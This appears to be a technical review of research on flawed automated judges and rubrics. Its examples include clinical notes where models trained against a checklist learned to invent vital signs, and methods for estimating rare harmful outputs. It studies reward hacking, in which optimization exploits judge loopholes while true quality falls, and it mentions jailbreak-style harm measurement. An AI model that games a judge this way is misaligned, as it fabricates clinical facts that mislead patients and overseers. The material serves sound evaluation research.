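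Off-policy examples can introduce such a bias. Suppose a team pairs each note from the base model with a better note from a stronger model. If the stronger model always uses bullet points, the reward model can predict every choice correctly by rewarding bullet points. Training against that reward model then produces more bullet points without necessarily improving the notes.

Taking both outputs in a pair from the same model removes this shortcut, but the reward model still learns which differences matter among the stronger model's outputs, and the base model's outputs may differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions. They drew each pair of answers from either the base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer. They then trained a reward model on these choices and trained the base model against it.

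With pairs from the base model, the trained model won 26.8% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. It won 22.4% with pairs from Gemini and 30.7% with both. But adding the Gemini pairs did not improve its score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, which was 0.303 with both and 0.304 with base-model pairs alone. Because GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model to favour superficial features that GPT-4.1 rates highly. They conclude that adding 5,000 off-policy responses to the same number of on-policy ones did not help.

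The evidence for this explanation is limited. With 1,000 test prompts, a difference of 3.9 points in win rate is only about twice its standard error, so part of the gain may be chance. The flat HealthBench score shows that the extra data added little medical skill, but it doesn't show what the reward model learned instead. Zhang and colleagues note that others have trained such reward models successfully on off-policy data, using up to 20 million samples. With enough varied sources, the features that identify any one source become a poor guide to quality. Few teams could collect that many labels in a specialized field such as medicine.

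Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how accurately judges trained on some models' answers assess answers from other models. The judges had to pick the correct answer from two written by the same model. On mathematics problems, judges trained on answers from weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from stronger models. The change was mild in the other direction. On weaker models' answers, judges trained on stronger models' answers scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above judges trained on weaker models' answers. New questions often reduced accuracy more than new answers did, with drops of up to 10.2 points in 17 of 18 comparisons.

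So off-policy training data doesn't always ruin a judge's accuracy. But these answers were objectively right or wrong, which gives the judge something other than style to learn from, and Singh and colleagues did not train models against the judges. Accuracy on a fixed test can be misleading when models are trained against a judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reasoning judges with and without extra training. The reference rated the model trained against the improved judge as high as 803, but by step 460 that rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the model trained against the original judge.

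A team that plans to retrain on off-policy samples should prefer an explicit reward model to an implicit one. An implicit reward model is a language model that scores an output by the probability it assigns to that output, while an explicit one adds a separate scoring layer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in individual words and generalize worse to unfamiliar outputs.

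### Refining rubrics on pairs of very good answers

Zhang and colleagues address this by using off-policy answers to write rubrics instead of fitting a reward model to them. A criterion such as "mentions that urgent imaging is required" applies to any answer, regardless of its author or style. They refine the rubric on pairs of answers that already score highly on it, in keeping with their theorem about errors at high scores.

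GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric for each prompt from the prompt alone, then revises it to separate the two top-scoring answers in the pool. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion for urgent imaging, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27. Each repeat of this process compares the answers that score highest under the latest rubric. The most varied pool contained answers from 16 leading models.

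During training, a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. The results on medical questions were:

| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair of very good answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
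| Refined on four pairs of very good answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four very good and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The initial rubrics did worse than the reward model trained on base-model pairs, so using a rubric is not enough. The best refined rubrics beat all three reward models on both measures. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rate, which could favour the rubrics, but the HealthBench scores rose too. The win rate also improved in general conversation, from 31.3% to 39.7% on one set of prompts, and in finance, from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early, then declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined only late.

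The refined rubrics remained poor at ranking very good answers. Refining them with the four diverse pairs raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 on high-quality answers from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. Rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria often produce ties. The figure doesn't separate ties from wrong choices, which matters because a wrong choice pushes training in the wrong direction, while a tie gives it no direction. The four less diverse pairs gave slightly higher agreement but worse training results, so agreement on high-quality pairs can't fully explain why diverse answers helped.

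The experiment is of limited use to a team with few labels, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues did not refine any rubrics on pairs from the base model, so the results don't show that off-policy pairs are better than on-policy ones for this purpose. Each rubric also covers only one prompt, so refining one doesn't improve the others. Labelling four pairs for each of 5,000 prompts would mean 20,000 comparisons, or more than 3,300 hours of an expert's time at ten minutes each. A team with eight labels therefore needs one rubric that covers every prompt.

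### What a rubric editor may change

The editor of a shared rubric, whether a person or a language model, needs enough freedom to fix the fault but should leave the rest unchanged. In the clinical experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues let a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the entire checklist. It could add, remove or reorganize criteria, but the checklist still had to produce nine scores from 0 to 2 that added up to the judge's score.

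Such a fixed format can limit a correction. The vital-signs item contributes at most 2 of the 18 points, or 0.11 on the judge's scale. If the editor removes all credit for invented vital signs from that item alone, the odds of such a note after an exact tilt at β = 10 fall by a factor of only about three. If the fault is serious, the editor needs a way to lower the whole score, for example through a rule that reduces several items at once.

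Dandapanthula and colleagues also required the editor to justify every substantive change with a disagreement between the judge and the reference on one of the labelled notes. The editor had to check the reference's criticism against the transcript and the note, and ignore it if the note didn't contain the alleged error. It could then generalize, for instance from an invented blood pressure to all unsupported claims. If it found no real disagreement, it had to return the checklist unchanged. These rules also kept the experiment fair, because an editor with prior knowledge of invented vital signs could otherwise have added the right rule whatever the labels showed.

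Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that clearer rubric wording can make judges agree more with each other without detectably improving their agreement with human experts, which is a reason to tie edits specifically to the true reward. They had a language model rewrite the rubric criteria on which five judges disagreed most, without showing it any human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

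Unnecessary edits are also risky, because any new wording can change scores that were already right. To guard against this, Shahidi and colleagues require every new reason to reject an output to come with a new reason to accept one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything. They also limit the length of the instructions to stop them growing with each round. They choose which version to keep using a separate set of labelled examples that the editor never sees.

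Requiring an observed disagreement excludes some useful knowledge. An experienced clinician may know that language models invent normal examination findings, even if none of the eight labelled notes has this fault. The team can still use this knowledge by writing a note that does, or prompting a model to write one, and sending it to the judge and the expert. If the judge overrates the note, the editor has an observed disagreement to work from; otherwise, the rubric can stay as it is.

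## Tests of off-policy labelling from start to finish

Choosing and labelling samples carefully is worthwhile only if training against the corrected judge produces a better model. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on clinical notes and trivia questions with two possible answers, and in small simulations. They trained a language model to write full texts only in the clinical experiment, so that experiment matters most to a team deciding what to do. In the trivia experiment and the simulations, they replaced training with an exact calculation.

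Five of the six researchers list Abridge AI as an affiliation, and the two lead authors did the work as interns there. Abridge makes products that generate clinical notes and lists avoiding clinically relevant errors as a minimum requirement for them, so it has an interest in showing that the problem can be fixed. But the researchers published their code and prompts, and they report a comparison in which a simpler method did at least as well as their own.

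### Clinical notes

The transcripts came from ACI-Bench, a collection of doctor–patient conversations. Qwen3-4B wrote the notes, Qwen3-8B judged them with the nine-item completeness checklist, and GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true reward. Each run had five steps.

1. The reviewer labelled one note from each of eight visits. In one version the notes came from the base model, and in the other they came from the envelope. Both versions used the same eight visits.
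2. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the checklist in response to these labels.
3. The judge rescored the fixed pool of 256 base-model notes with the new checklist. For each of the 16 visits in the pool, the researchers paired the best note with the worst and the second best with the second worst.
4. They trained the base model on these 32 comparisons with DPO, for 32, 64 or 128 updates.
5. The trained model wrote four notes for each of 16 new visits, and the reviewer scored all 64.

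The researchers did this with three random seeds. Each seed changed the labelled notes, the rewritten checklist and the random choices in training, so every figure below for a trained model is based on 192 notes pooled from three separately trained models. A note counts as a severe fabrication if it contains at least three numerical vital signs that the transcript doesn't support.

| Updates | Severe fabrications, base-model labels | Severe fabrications, envelope labels | Quality, base-model labels | Quality, envelope labels |
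|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

After 32 updates, the source of the labels made no visible difference because training had not yet started to exploit the judge. After 128 updates, it made a large difference. The 95% interval for the rate of severe fabrications was 4.7% to 42.2% with base-model labels and 0% to 4.2% with envelope labels. The rates differed by 18.8 percentage points (4.7 to 40.6), and quality differed by 0.095 (0.049 to 0.150).

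The intervals for base-model labels are wide mostly because of one seed, whose model wrote 26 of the 38 severe fabrications. Its fabrication rate was 41%, while the other two models averaged 9%. With envelope labels, no model wrote more than three severe fabrications in 64 notes. All three models trained with base-model labels also ended up with lower quality than the untrained model. Three seeds are enough to make the direction of the effect believable, but too few to show whether eight base-model labels typically leave a severe fabrication rate near 5% or near 40%.

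The original judge's average score rose from 0.830 to 0.875 with base-model labels and to 0.852 with envelope labels, so a team watching only that score would have preferred the worse model.

Envelope labels prevented harm, but they didn't produce a detectably better model. Quality, measured by the reviewer's overall score, was 0.658 (0.607 to 0.702) after 128 updates, compared with 0.651 (0.608 to 0.693) before training. This may be because the base model was already near the best that 32 comparisons among its own notes could teach it, or because a completeness checklist is a poor guide to quality even after correction.

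### Runs without labels and repeated runs

To see what base-model labels achieved, the researchers trained one model against the uncorrected judge, using one seed and 64 updates. Its quality was 0.528, and 15 of its 64 notes were severe fabrications. With the same seed, eight base-model labels on ordinary notes gave only slightly better results, with a quality of 0.573 and 13 severe fabrications. Envelope labels gave a quality of 0.651 and no severe fabrications.

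Another check was less favourable to the envelope. The researchers kept the labelled notes and rewritten checklists from this seed and repeated only the training, twice, with new random choices. Of 128 notes for each checklist, 10 were severe fabrications with the envelope's checklist and 15 with the base model's. The quality gaps still favoured the envelope, but one was only 0.011 (−0.023 to 0.045) and the other 0.070 (0.027 to 0.111).

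The checklist that allowed no severe fabrications in its first run allowed a rate of about 8% in the repeats, well above the untrained model's 1.6%. Across all three runs, the rate was 5% for the envelope's checklist and 15% for the other. The difference is still worthwhile, but the 1.0% in the main result probably makes the correction look more reliable than it is. A team should train more than once before trusting a corrected judge, even if it can't get more labels.

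### Why a rule against invented vital signs wasn't enough

All six rewritten checklists gained rules about sticking to the transcript. The researchers printed the two from the first seed. Both include a rule against accepting invented vital signs, but they set different penalties for a note that contains them.

In the checklist written from base-model notes, an unsupported claim "caps its affected category at 1" out of 2, although widespread invention may lower the score to 0. A truthful note that records the vital signs only as normal also gets 1, as partial credit, and a note that leaves the section out gets 0. A note with an invented blood pressure can therefore score as high as the truthful note and higher than the one that leaves the section out.

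The checklist written from envelope notes has a much firmer rule: "Any fabricated set of numeric vitals is substantially misleading and scores 0." A truthful "vital signs normal" can still earn credit, so it now scores higher than invented numbers. The other envelope checklists also gave invented numbers the minimum score, while the other base-model checklists only capped or reduced the score.

Training used only which note in a pair scored higher, so a single point could decide which of two otherwise equal notes the model learned to imitate. This explanation fits the results well but isn't proven, because nobody tested the rule on its own and a small judge may not apply a checklist exactly as written.

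Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice in *CARE*. Their method monitors a model during training and adds rules to the rubric when it finds the model exploiting a loophole. In one version, breaking such a rule reduced the whole reward to zero. In another, it counted as one failed criterion in the average, so the model could make up for it by doing well on other criteria. The model trained with the stricter version scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 80.8 for the other. It also did better on the two other tests.

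The envelope's checklist is only partly strict in this sense, because a note with invented vital signs gets zero on just one of nine items and can still score 16 out of 18. A zero for the whole note would be a stronger deterrent, but as Li and colleagues point out, the stricter reward also amplifies the effect of a badly specified rule.

### Trivia questions with two answers

In the clinical experiment, luck in rewriting the checklist or in training could hide or exaggerate the effect of the labels. The trivia experiment removes both sources of luck. Qwen3.8-27B answered questions after a user suggested a wrong answer. Its instructions were to ignore the user's belief and included a verified fact supporting the correct answer, so it was wrong only 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model, instructed instead to give 1 to a response that reinforced the user's belief, 0 to a neutral answer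 or polite correction, and −1 to a hostile response. The true reward was 0 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one.

Dandapanthula and colleagues overwrote the judge's score on each labelled answer, so no editor had to turn the label into a rule. They also computed the exponential tilt exactly, which avoided training runs that could stop early or go wrong. They used the same random numbers for every source of labels and averaged over 512 repetitions. Any remaining difference between the sources therefore comes from which answers received labels.

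With the uncorrected judge at β = 4, the model was wrong 37.7% of the time. Labels on 58 questions changed this as follows.

| Measure | Base model | Judge-optimized model | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error after 64 labels | 37.4% | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| Error after 256 labels | 33.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Error after 58 distinct labels | 36.9% | 21.6% | 19.4% |
| Labels needed to cover all 116 answers | more than 14,000 | 1,055 | 450 |

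Half of the envelope samples were wrong answers, compared with 3% of the base-model samples. The gap in error remains at 58 distinct labels, so repeated labels don't explain it. Once all 116 answers have labels, every source gives the same error of 0.06%.

The result held across four separate sets of questions and with a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-9B. With about 4.4 labels per question, envelope labels reduced the error to 1.7–2.7% in all eight combinations, while base-model labels left it above 33%. But when optimization was strong (β = 8), 64 labels reduced the error only from 89.5% to 47.3%, because training concentrates on whichever wrong answers still lack a label.

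Labels collected for one kind of conversation can also do harm in another. The researchers applied the corrected rewards to conversations where the user denied the correct answer instead of suggesting a wrong one. The uncorrected judge was harmless there, with an error of 3.4% compared with the base model's 4.3%. Envelope labels lowered the error to 2.4%, but base-model labels raised it to 4.6%, probably because the base-model labels replaced the judge's scores for correct answers but not for wrong ones, which disrupted a comparison the judge had been getting right.

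The experiment clearly supports the central claim about base-model samples, but it provides less evidence about the envelope formula. The researchers set S to 3, and at β = 4 this makes the two answers to a question almost equally likely under the envelope, regardless of their probabilities under the judge-optimized model. They could have got nearly the same samples by picking one of the two answers with equal probability for each question. Since the possible outputs were known, they could also have labelled each of the 58 suggested wrong answers once, but neither method is available for clinical notes.

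### Does the weighting help?

The envelope gives extra weight to outputs that the judge-optimized model rarely writes. To test whether this weighting matters, the researchers also labelled plain samples from that model in the clinical experiment. These are the results after 64 updates, over the same three seeds.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Severe fabrications in 192 notes | Quality |
|---|---|---|
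| Base model | 29 | 0.589 |
| Envelope, accepting 50% of drafts | 11 | 0.630 |
| Envelope, accepting 80% of drafts | 4 | 0.666 |
| Judge-optimized model, accepting every draft | 1 | 0.680 |

Among the three off-policy sources, the results improve as the weighting gets weaker. The differences in quality between neighbouring rows are small enough to be chance. For example, plain samples beat the 80% envelope by 0.014, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.057. The difference in unsupported claims is clearer, with 3.56 per note for plain samples, 4.62 for the 80% envelope and 6.72 for the base model. The interval for the difference between plain samples and the 80% envelope, 0.28 to 2.03, excludes zero. Nothing in this test, the only one with real texts, suggests that the weighting helped, and it may have hurt slightly.

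The weighting had little to add because training had already made the error common enough for plain sampling to find. In the run without labels, 15 of 64 notes from a model trained against the uncorrected judge were severe fabrications. At that rate, eight plain samples have an 88% chance of including at least one, while eight base-model samples have a 12% chance. With an 80% acceptance target, the two sources also picked mostly the same notes.

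In the trivia experiment, the weighting helped a little. Of the plain samples from the judge-optimized model, 37.7% were wrong answers instead of half, which is good enough for most questions. But some wrong answers remained unlikely even after training, and covering all of them took more than twice as many labels. With the smaller judge, the two sources were within 0.2 percentage points of each other up to 64 labels, and the envelope did better only with 128 or more.

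The weighting made a large difference only in the simulations. Each simulation had between one and thirteen good outputs and four bad ones, and the base model produced the bad ones 1% of the time in total. The judge overrated all four bad outputs equally in one set of simulations and gave them bonuses of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 in another. As in the trivia experiment, a label replaced the judge's score.

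With the unequal bonuses and β = 2, the regret was about 4.0 without labels. After 64 base-model labels, it was still 3.96 in the smallest simulation. Labelling plain samples from the judge-optimized model corrected only the error with the largest bonus, and the regret stayed above 3.4 for every number of labels tested. With 64 envelope labels, the regret fell below 0.2 in simulations of every size.

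Plain samples can therefore fail when a judge has several unequal errors, but this is weak evidence that the envelope would work for long texts. The envelope also samples harmless rare outputs more often, so each additional one makes the bad ones harder to find. With unequal bonuses, removing 90% of the regret took up to 16 labels when there were five outputs, up to 32 when there were nine and up to 64 when there were seventeen. With equal bonuses, seventeen outputs and only 16 labels, the envelope was no better than the base model. A language model has too many harmless rare texts to count. With only seventeen outputs, a team could simply label each one once.

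The researchers also used the true reward to set M and S in the simulations, which a real team couldn't do.

Most of the practical benefit therefore seems to come from training once against the uncorrected judge and labelling the resulting outputs, which requires no sequence probabilities and no choice of M or S. If the judge probably has several unequal errors, the obvious alternative to weighting is a second round of training and labelling. Dandapanthula and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work, so nobody has compared the two on the same judge.

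### An earlier run with older models

Dandapanthula and colleagues also ran the clinical experiment with an older set of models: Qwen2.5-14B as the writer, Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and Claude Opus 4.8 as both reviewer and editor. They used only one seed but evaluated 1,600 notes for each version.

| Training | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Notes with any substantive fabrication | Reviewer's score out of 18 |
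|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81% | 71.9% | 12.36 |
| Uncorrected judge | 22.12% | 90.3% | 10.25 |
| Judge corrected with base-model labels | 17.38% | 90.3% | 10.70 |
| Judge corrected with envelope labels | 0.19% | 65.3% | 12.62 |

The newer experiment showed the same pattern, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a particular writer, judge or reviewer. Here the editor's response to the base-model notes was even narrower. It found one disagreement, about the treatment plan, and added a penalty only to that item. In response to the envelope notes, it added penalties for fabrication to four items.

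These percentages are less certain than the large number of notes suggests, because all 1,600 notes in each row of the table come from one trained model, and each correction comes from one batch of eight labels. Envelope labels almost eliminated invented sets of vital signs, but the reviewer still found at least one substantive fabrication in about two thirds of the notes.

### How far the results reach

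No physician scored any of the notes. In the main experiment, the same model supplied the labels and evaluated the results, so a mistaken preference in that model could enter the checklist and then count as an improvement. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also relies on a stronger model to measure true quality, observes that a fixed bias in a judge shifts its curve by a constant and so can't make two curves diverge. Likewise, a reviewer that scored every note too low by the same amount couldn't have produced the gap in quality between base-model and envelope labels, but one that marked down a particular style could have. The counts of invented vital signs are more reliable, because anyone can check a number against a transcript.

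A more serious limit is that everyone involved knew, in effect, what to look for. The original checklist rewarded documented vital signs, and the trivia judge had explicit instructions to reward agreement. The clinical reviewer's instructions warn against rewarding invented vital signs and explain in detail how to count them, so each label came with a count of the fault under study. Base-model labels came with the same count, so the comparison is fair. But a physician without such instructions might lower a note's score without mentioning the blood pressure, and the editor would have less information to use.

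Correcting one known flaw also leaves the others in place. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, even models trained with strong judges lost to their untrained versions when similar judges gave an overall opinion without the rubric. The trained models won at most 37.6% of the time.

A correction can create a new flaw. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, using measures of word overlap as the reward. A penalty meant to stop the models from gaming the answer format raised the rate of word-for-word copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 under a different fix used alone. An automated judge would still have rated the copied answers as highly faithful to the documents. The clinical experiment would probably have caught a side effect that large, since the reviewer also scored overall quality and counted unsupported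 claims, but with 16 visits it could easily have missed a smaller one.

No independent replication or critique of the experiments seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest outside support comes from Yang and colleagues, whose adversarial rubric repair improved the rubrics written by all five language models they used, although the improvement on one benchmark varied from 1% to 19%. Their results support showing an editor the outputs that a judge overrates, but don't show whether the envelope is the best way to find those outputs.

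## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

A team that finds a judge's error still doesn't know how often it occurs. In the clinical experiment, 15 of 64 notes (23%) from the model trained against the uncorrected judge were severe fabrications, compared with 1.6% of the base model's notes. Sampling from the trained model finds the fault quickly, but the 23% rate applies only to that model. A team that wants the rate for the base model, or for a corrected model in which the fault is now rare, must sample that model directly or adjust for having sampled a different one.

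### Weighting each output

*Importance sampling* makes this adjustment. Let π be the model whose failure rate the team wants to know, and let q be the *proposal*, the distribution that the outputs actually come from. Let B(x) be 1 if output x is a failure and 0 otherwise. With n outputs drawn from q, the estimate of the failure rate μ is

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ)·B(xᵢ), where w(x) = π(x)/q(x).

In the earlier example with two possible notes, the base model invented vital signs 2% of the time, and an exact tilt at β = 20 raised this to 53%. Each note with invented vital signs from the tilted model therefore has a weight of 0.02/0.53, or about 0.038. If 53 of 100 notes from the tilted model contain invented vital signs, the estimated rate for the base model is 53 × 0.038/100, or about 2%.

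The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q can produce every failure that π can. The average of w·B under q is Σ q(x)·(π(x)/q(x))·B(x), where q cancels and leaves Σ π(x)·B(x) = μ. q doesn't need to be able to produce π's good outputs, because they add nothing to the sum.

The ideal proposal is π restricted to its failures, q*(x) = π(x)·B(x)/μ. Every draw is then a failure with weight μ, so one draw gives μ exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing μ, but a practical one should resemble it by producing failures often and in the same proportions as π does.

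### How many samples a good proposal saves

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates these two requirements. If q produces a failure with probability r, the squared relative standard error of the estimate is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + V/r].

V is the variance of the weights among failures, divided by the square of their mean. It is zero when q produces the different failures in the right proportions.

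Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁴ and the team wants a relative standard error of 30%. With direct sampling, r = 10⁻⁴ and V = 0, so the team needs 9,999/0.09, or about 111,000 outputs. If 10% of the outputs from a proposal are failures and their weights are equal, the team needs 9/0.09, or 100 outputs. If the weights are uneven, with V = 10, it needs about 1,200.

The value of this saving depends on whether a clinician or an automated judge identifies the failures. Based on Croxford and colleagues' measurements, an automated judge could check 111,000 outputs for about $5,600, while a clinician would need 18,500 hours. Direct sampling is therefore practical at a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ if a reliable automated check exists. At 10⁻⁶, the same precision would cost about $560,000 even with the automated judge.

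### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose two kinds of failure, A and B, each account for half of the 10⁻⁴ rate. The proposal produces A 10% of the time but B only once in a million outputs. Each A then has a weight of 0.0005, and each B has a weight of 50.

A batch of 1,000 outputs will contain about 100 A's and, 99.9% of the time, no B. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true rate. Its 95% interval, about 0.00004 to 0.00006, looks precise but excludes the true rate. In about one batch in a thousand, a single B raises the estimate to about 0.05, about 500 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over all batches, but the team has only one batch.

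The usual check for this kind of estimate is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. In a batch without a B, all the failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues warn that failures missing from the sample can make the true value of V arbitrarily large while this measure remains high.

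Drawing half of the outputs from π caps every weight at 2, so one B adds at most 0.002 to the estimate. Most batches would still miss B, because 500 outputs from π contain one only 2.5% of the time. A team can guard against this better by using several proposals that find failures in different ways, since a large disagreement between their estimates suggests that at least one has missed some failures.

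### Steered models as proposals

Angell and colleagues built proposals by adjusting a model's internal activations during generation, which made harmful answers more likely. This *steering* requires no training, only access to the model's weights and examples of outputs with and without the fault.

They had two ways to make the steered model more like the original. At each token, they could mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's, so that the mixture could produce anything the original can. They could also let the steered model write only the opening tokens and have the original model finish the answer, in which case the probabilities of the later tokens cancel in the weight. They used a pilot run on a tenth of the queries to choose how strongly to steer, how much of each model to mix in, and when to switch models.

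On the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, estimates from 1,000 proposal samples per request generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

These models fail so rarely that comparing them on a single answer per request is misleading. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Qwen gave at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of requests, and Llama to 74.0%.

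The accuracy of the lowest estimates is less certain. A reference rate calculated from 10,000 samples is either zero or at least 10⁻⁴, so it can't confirm an estimate such as 5 × 10⁻¹², which the method gave for one request to the model Phi-4.

Each of these estimates also applies to only one prompt. When another language model reworded the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For the Phi-4 request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings had an estimated rate of 0.15%. A team checking clinical notes should therefore estimate the rate over many visits, because even a precise estimate for one transcript is a poor guide to the rate for the next.

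### Failures caused by rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) first formalized this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model M, a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from that distribution, when this probability is too small for ordinary sampling to measure. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

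The experiments used small transformers with one, two or four layers. A failure was the model choosing a particular token, which had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The true rates were measured on about 4 billion random inputs per setting, and each method had to estimate them with only 65,536 runs of the model.

The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that favoured the target token and weighted each one by its probability. The extrapolation methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated into its tail. Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling can only count failures that appear in its samples, and for the rarest tokens it often found none and returned zero. Extrapolation can give a positive estimate without an example of the failure,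 but the estimate then depends on the fitted distribution.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use multilevel splitting to estimate the probability of a rare failure. The method requires a score for how close the model is to failing, which here is the target token's lead over the strongest alternative token. It starts with many sets of activations. Each stage discards the sets with the lowest scores, copies the rest and varies the copies at random. If a tenth of the sets survive each of six stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁶.

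Multilevel splitting doesn't need the probabilities of the inputs, but the random variation relies on a fitted distribution of activations. A poor fit biases the estimates, and in some tests it made them far too low.

Whether splitting beat the best extrapolation method depended on how heavily the researchers penalized underestimates. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was more accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. A team that wants a cautious upper figure might reasonably prefer that bias, though it would cause more false alarms.

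These results cover very small models choosing a single token, which is very different from judging a full clinical note.

### Training a proposal

Steering requires examples of the failure, and the team may have none if the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a copy of the model to fail more often. The training signal rises as the failure becomes more likely, even if no sample contains the failure. When the failure was that the output contained a particular word, they used the word's log-probability, averaged over every position in the text. A penalty discourages the copy from departing too far from the original at any token, and this penalty grows when the weights become uneven.

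The tests of this *iterative unalignment* covered 319 events and two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word, because the model's next-token probabilities give a precise reference rate for such events. For words with a rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate the rate within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Even including the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less compute than direct sampling.

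The gains were much smaller when the failure required several words in any order. At best, the method was 11 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting training, for an event with a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶. For an event that occurred 0.7% of the time, it was about 146 times less efficient than direct sampling. Training a proposal is therefore worthwhile only for very rare failures.

If the signal rewards only some ways of failing, the copy learns only those, and the penalty won't make it produce the others. A signal that is too broad is safer than one that is too narrow. For example, to estimate how often a software agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the team could reward every deletion command. Many samples would then be harmless, but the proposal would be less likely to miss a real failure.

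### Sampling only the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate without a proposal. The method starts generating many texts with the original model and pauses them at set points. At each pause, it groups the texts by a progress signal and gives each group about the same number of continuations, copying texts in small groups and dropping some from large ones. It then divides each group's total weight equally among its texts. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished texts that are failures.

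The estimate is unbiased whatever the progress signal, but a poor signal makes it less precise. In a test where a small model wrote short stories, about 12 in a million were toxic. The best signals combined the model's internal activations early in the text with a toxicity score later on, and needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. The toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many. Even with the best signal, the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the rate being estimated, so a single run with 14,336 samples was not reliable.

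Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of harmful request, with 1,024 samples per run. In all three, their method's average over five runs was closer to the reference than the average for Angell and colleagues' method. But two of the failure rates were above 2%, where direct sampling is hard to improve on. At a rate of 2.6%, direct sampling would have a relative standard error of about 19%, while the new method's results varied by about 20%. At the lowest rate, 0.25%, the figures were 62% for direct sampling and 27% for the new method, though five runs measure this variation only roughly.

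The samples can also be reused if the definition of a failure changes, as it may when a team corrects its judge. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, the true rate rose more than sixfold. The best versions of their method used the old samples to estimate the new rate to within about 2%. Two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as failures.

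| Method | Needs the probability of each text? | Needs an extra model? | Needs a progress score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | No | No | No |
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Yes, of each output under both models | A steered version of the original | No, but it needs examples of the failure |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Yes, of each output under both models | A trained copy of the original | A signal for training the copy |
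| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, for unfinished texts |
| Input search (Wu and Hilton) | Yes, of each input | No | The target token's score guides the search |
| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | No | A fitted distribution of activations | Yes |

### Why long texts make the weights unstable

A text's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between π and q at each token accumulate. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 20%. Over 300 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √300, or about 3.5, so weights 30 times above or below the typical value are common.

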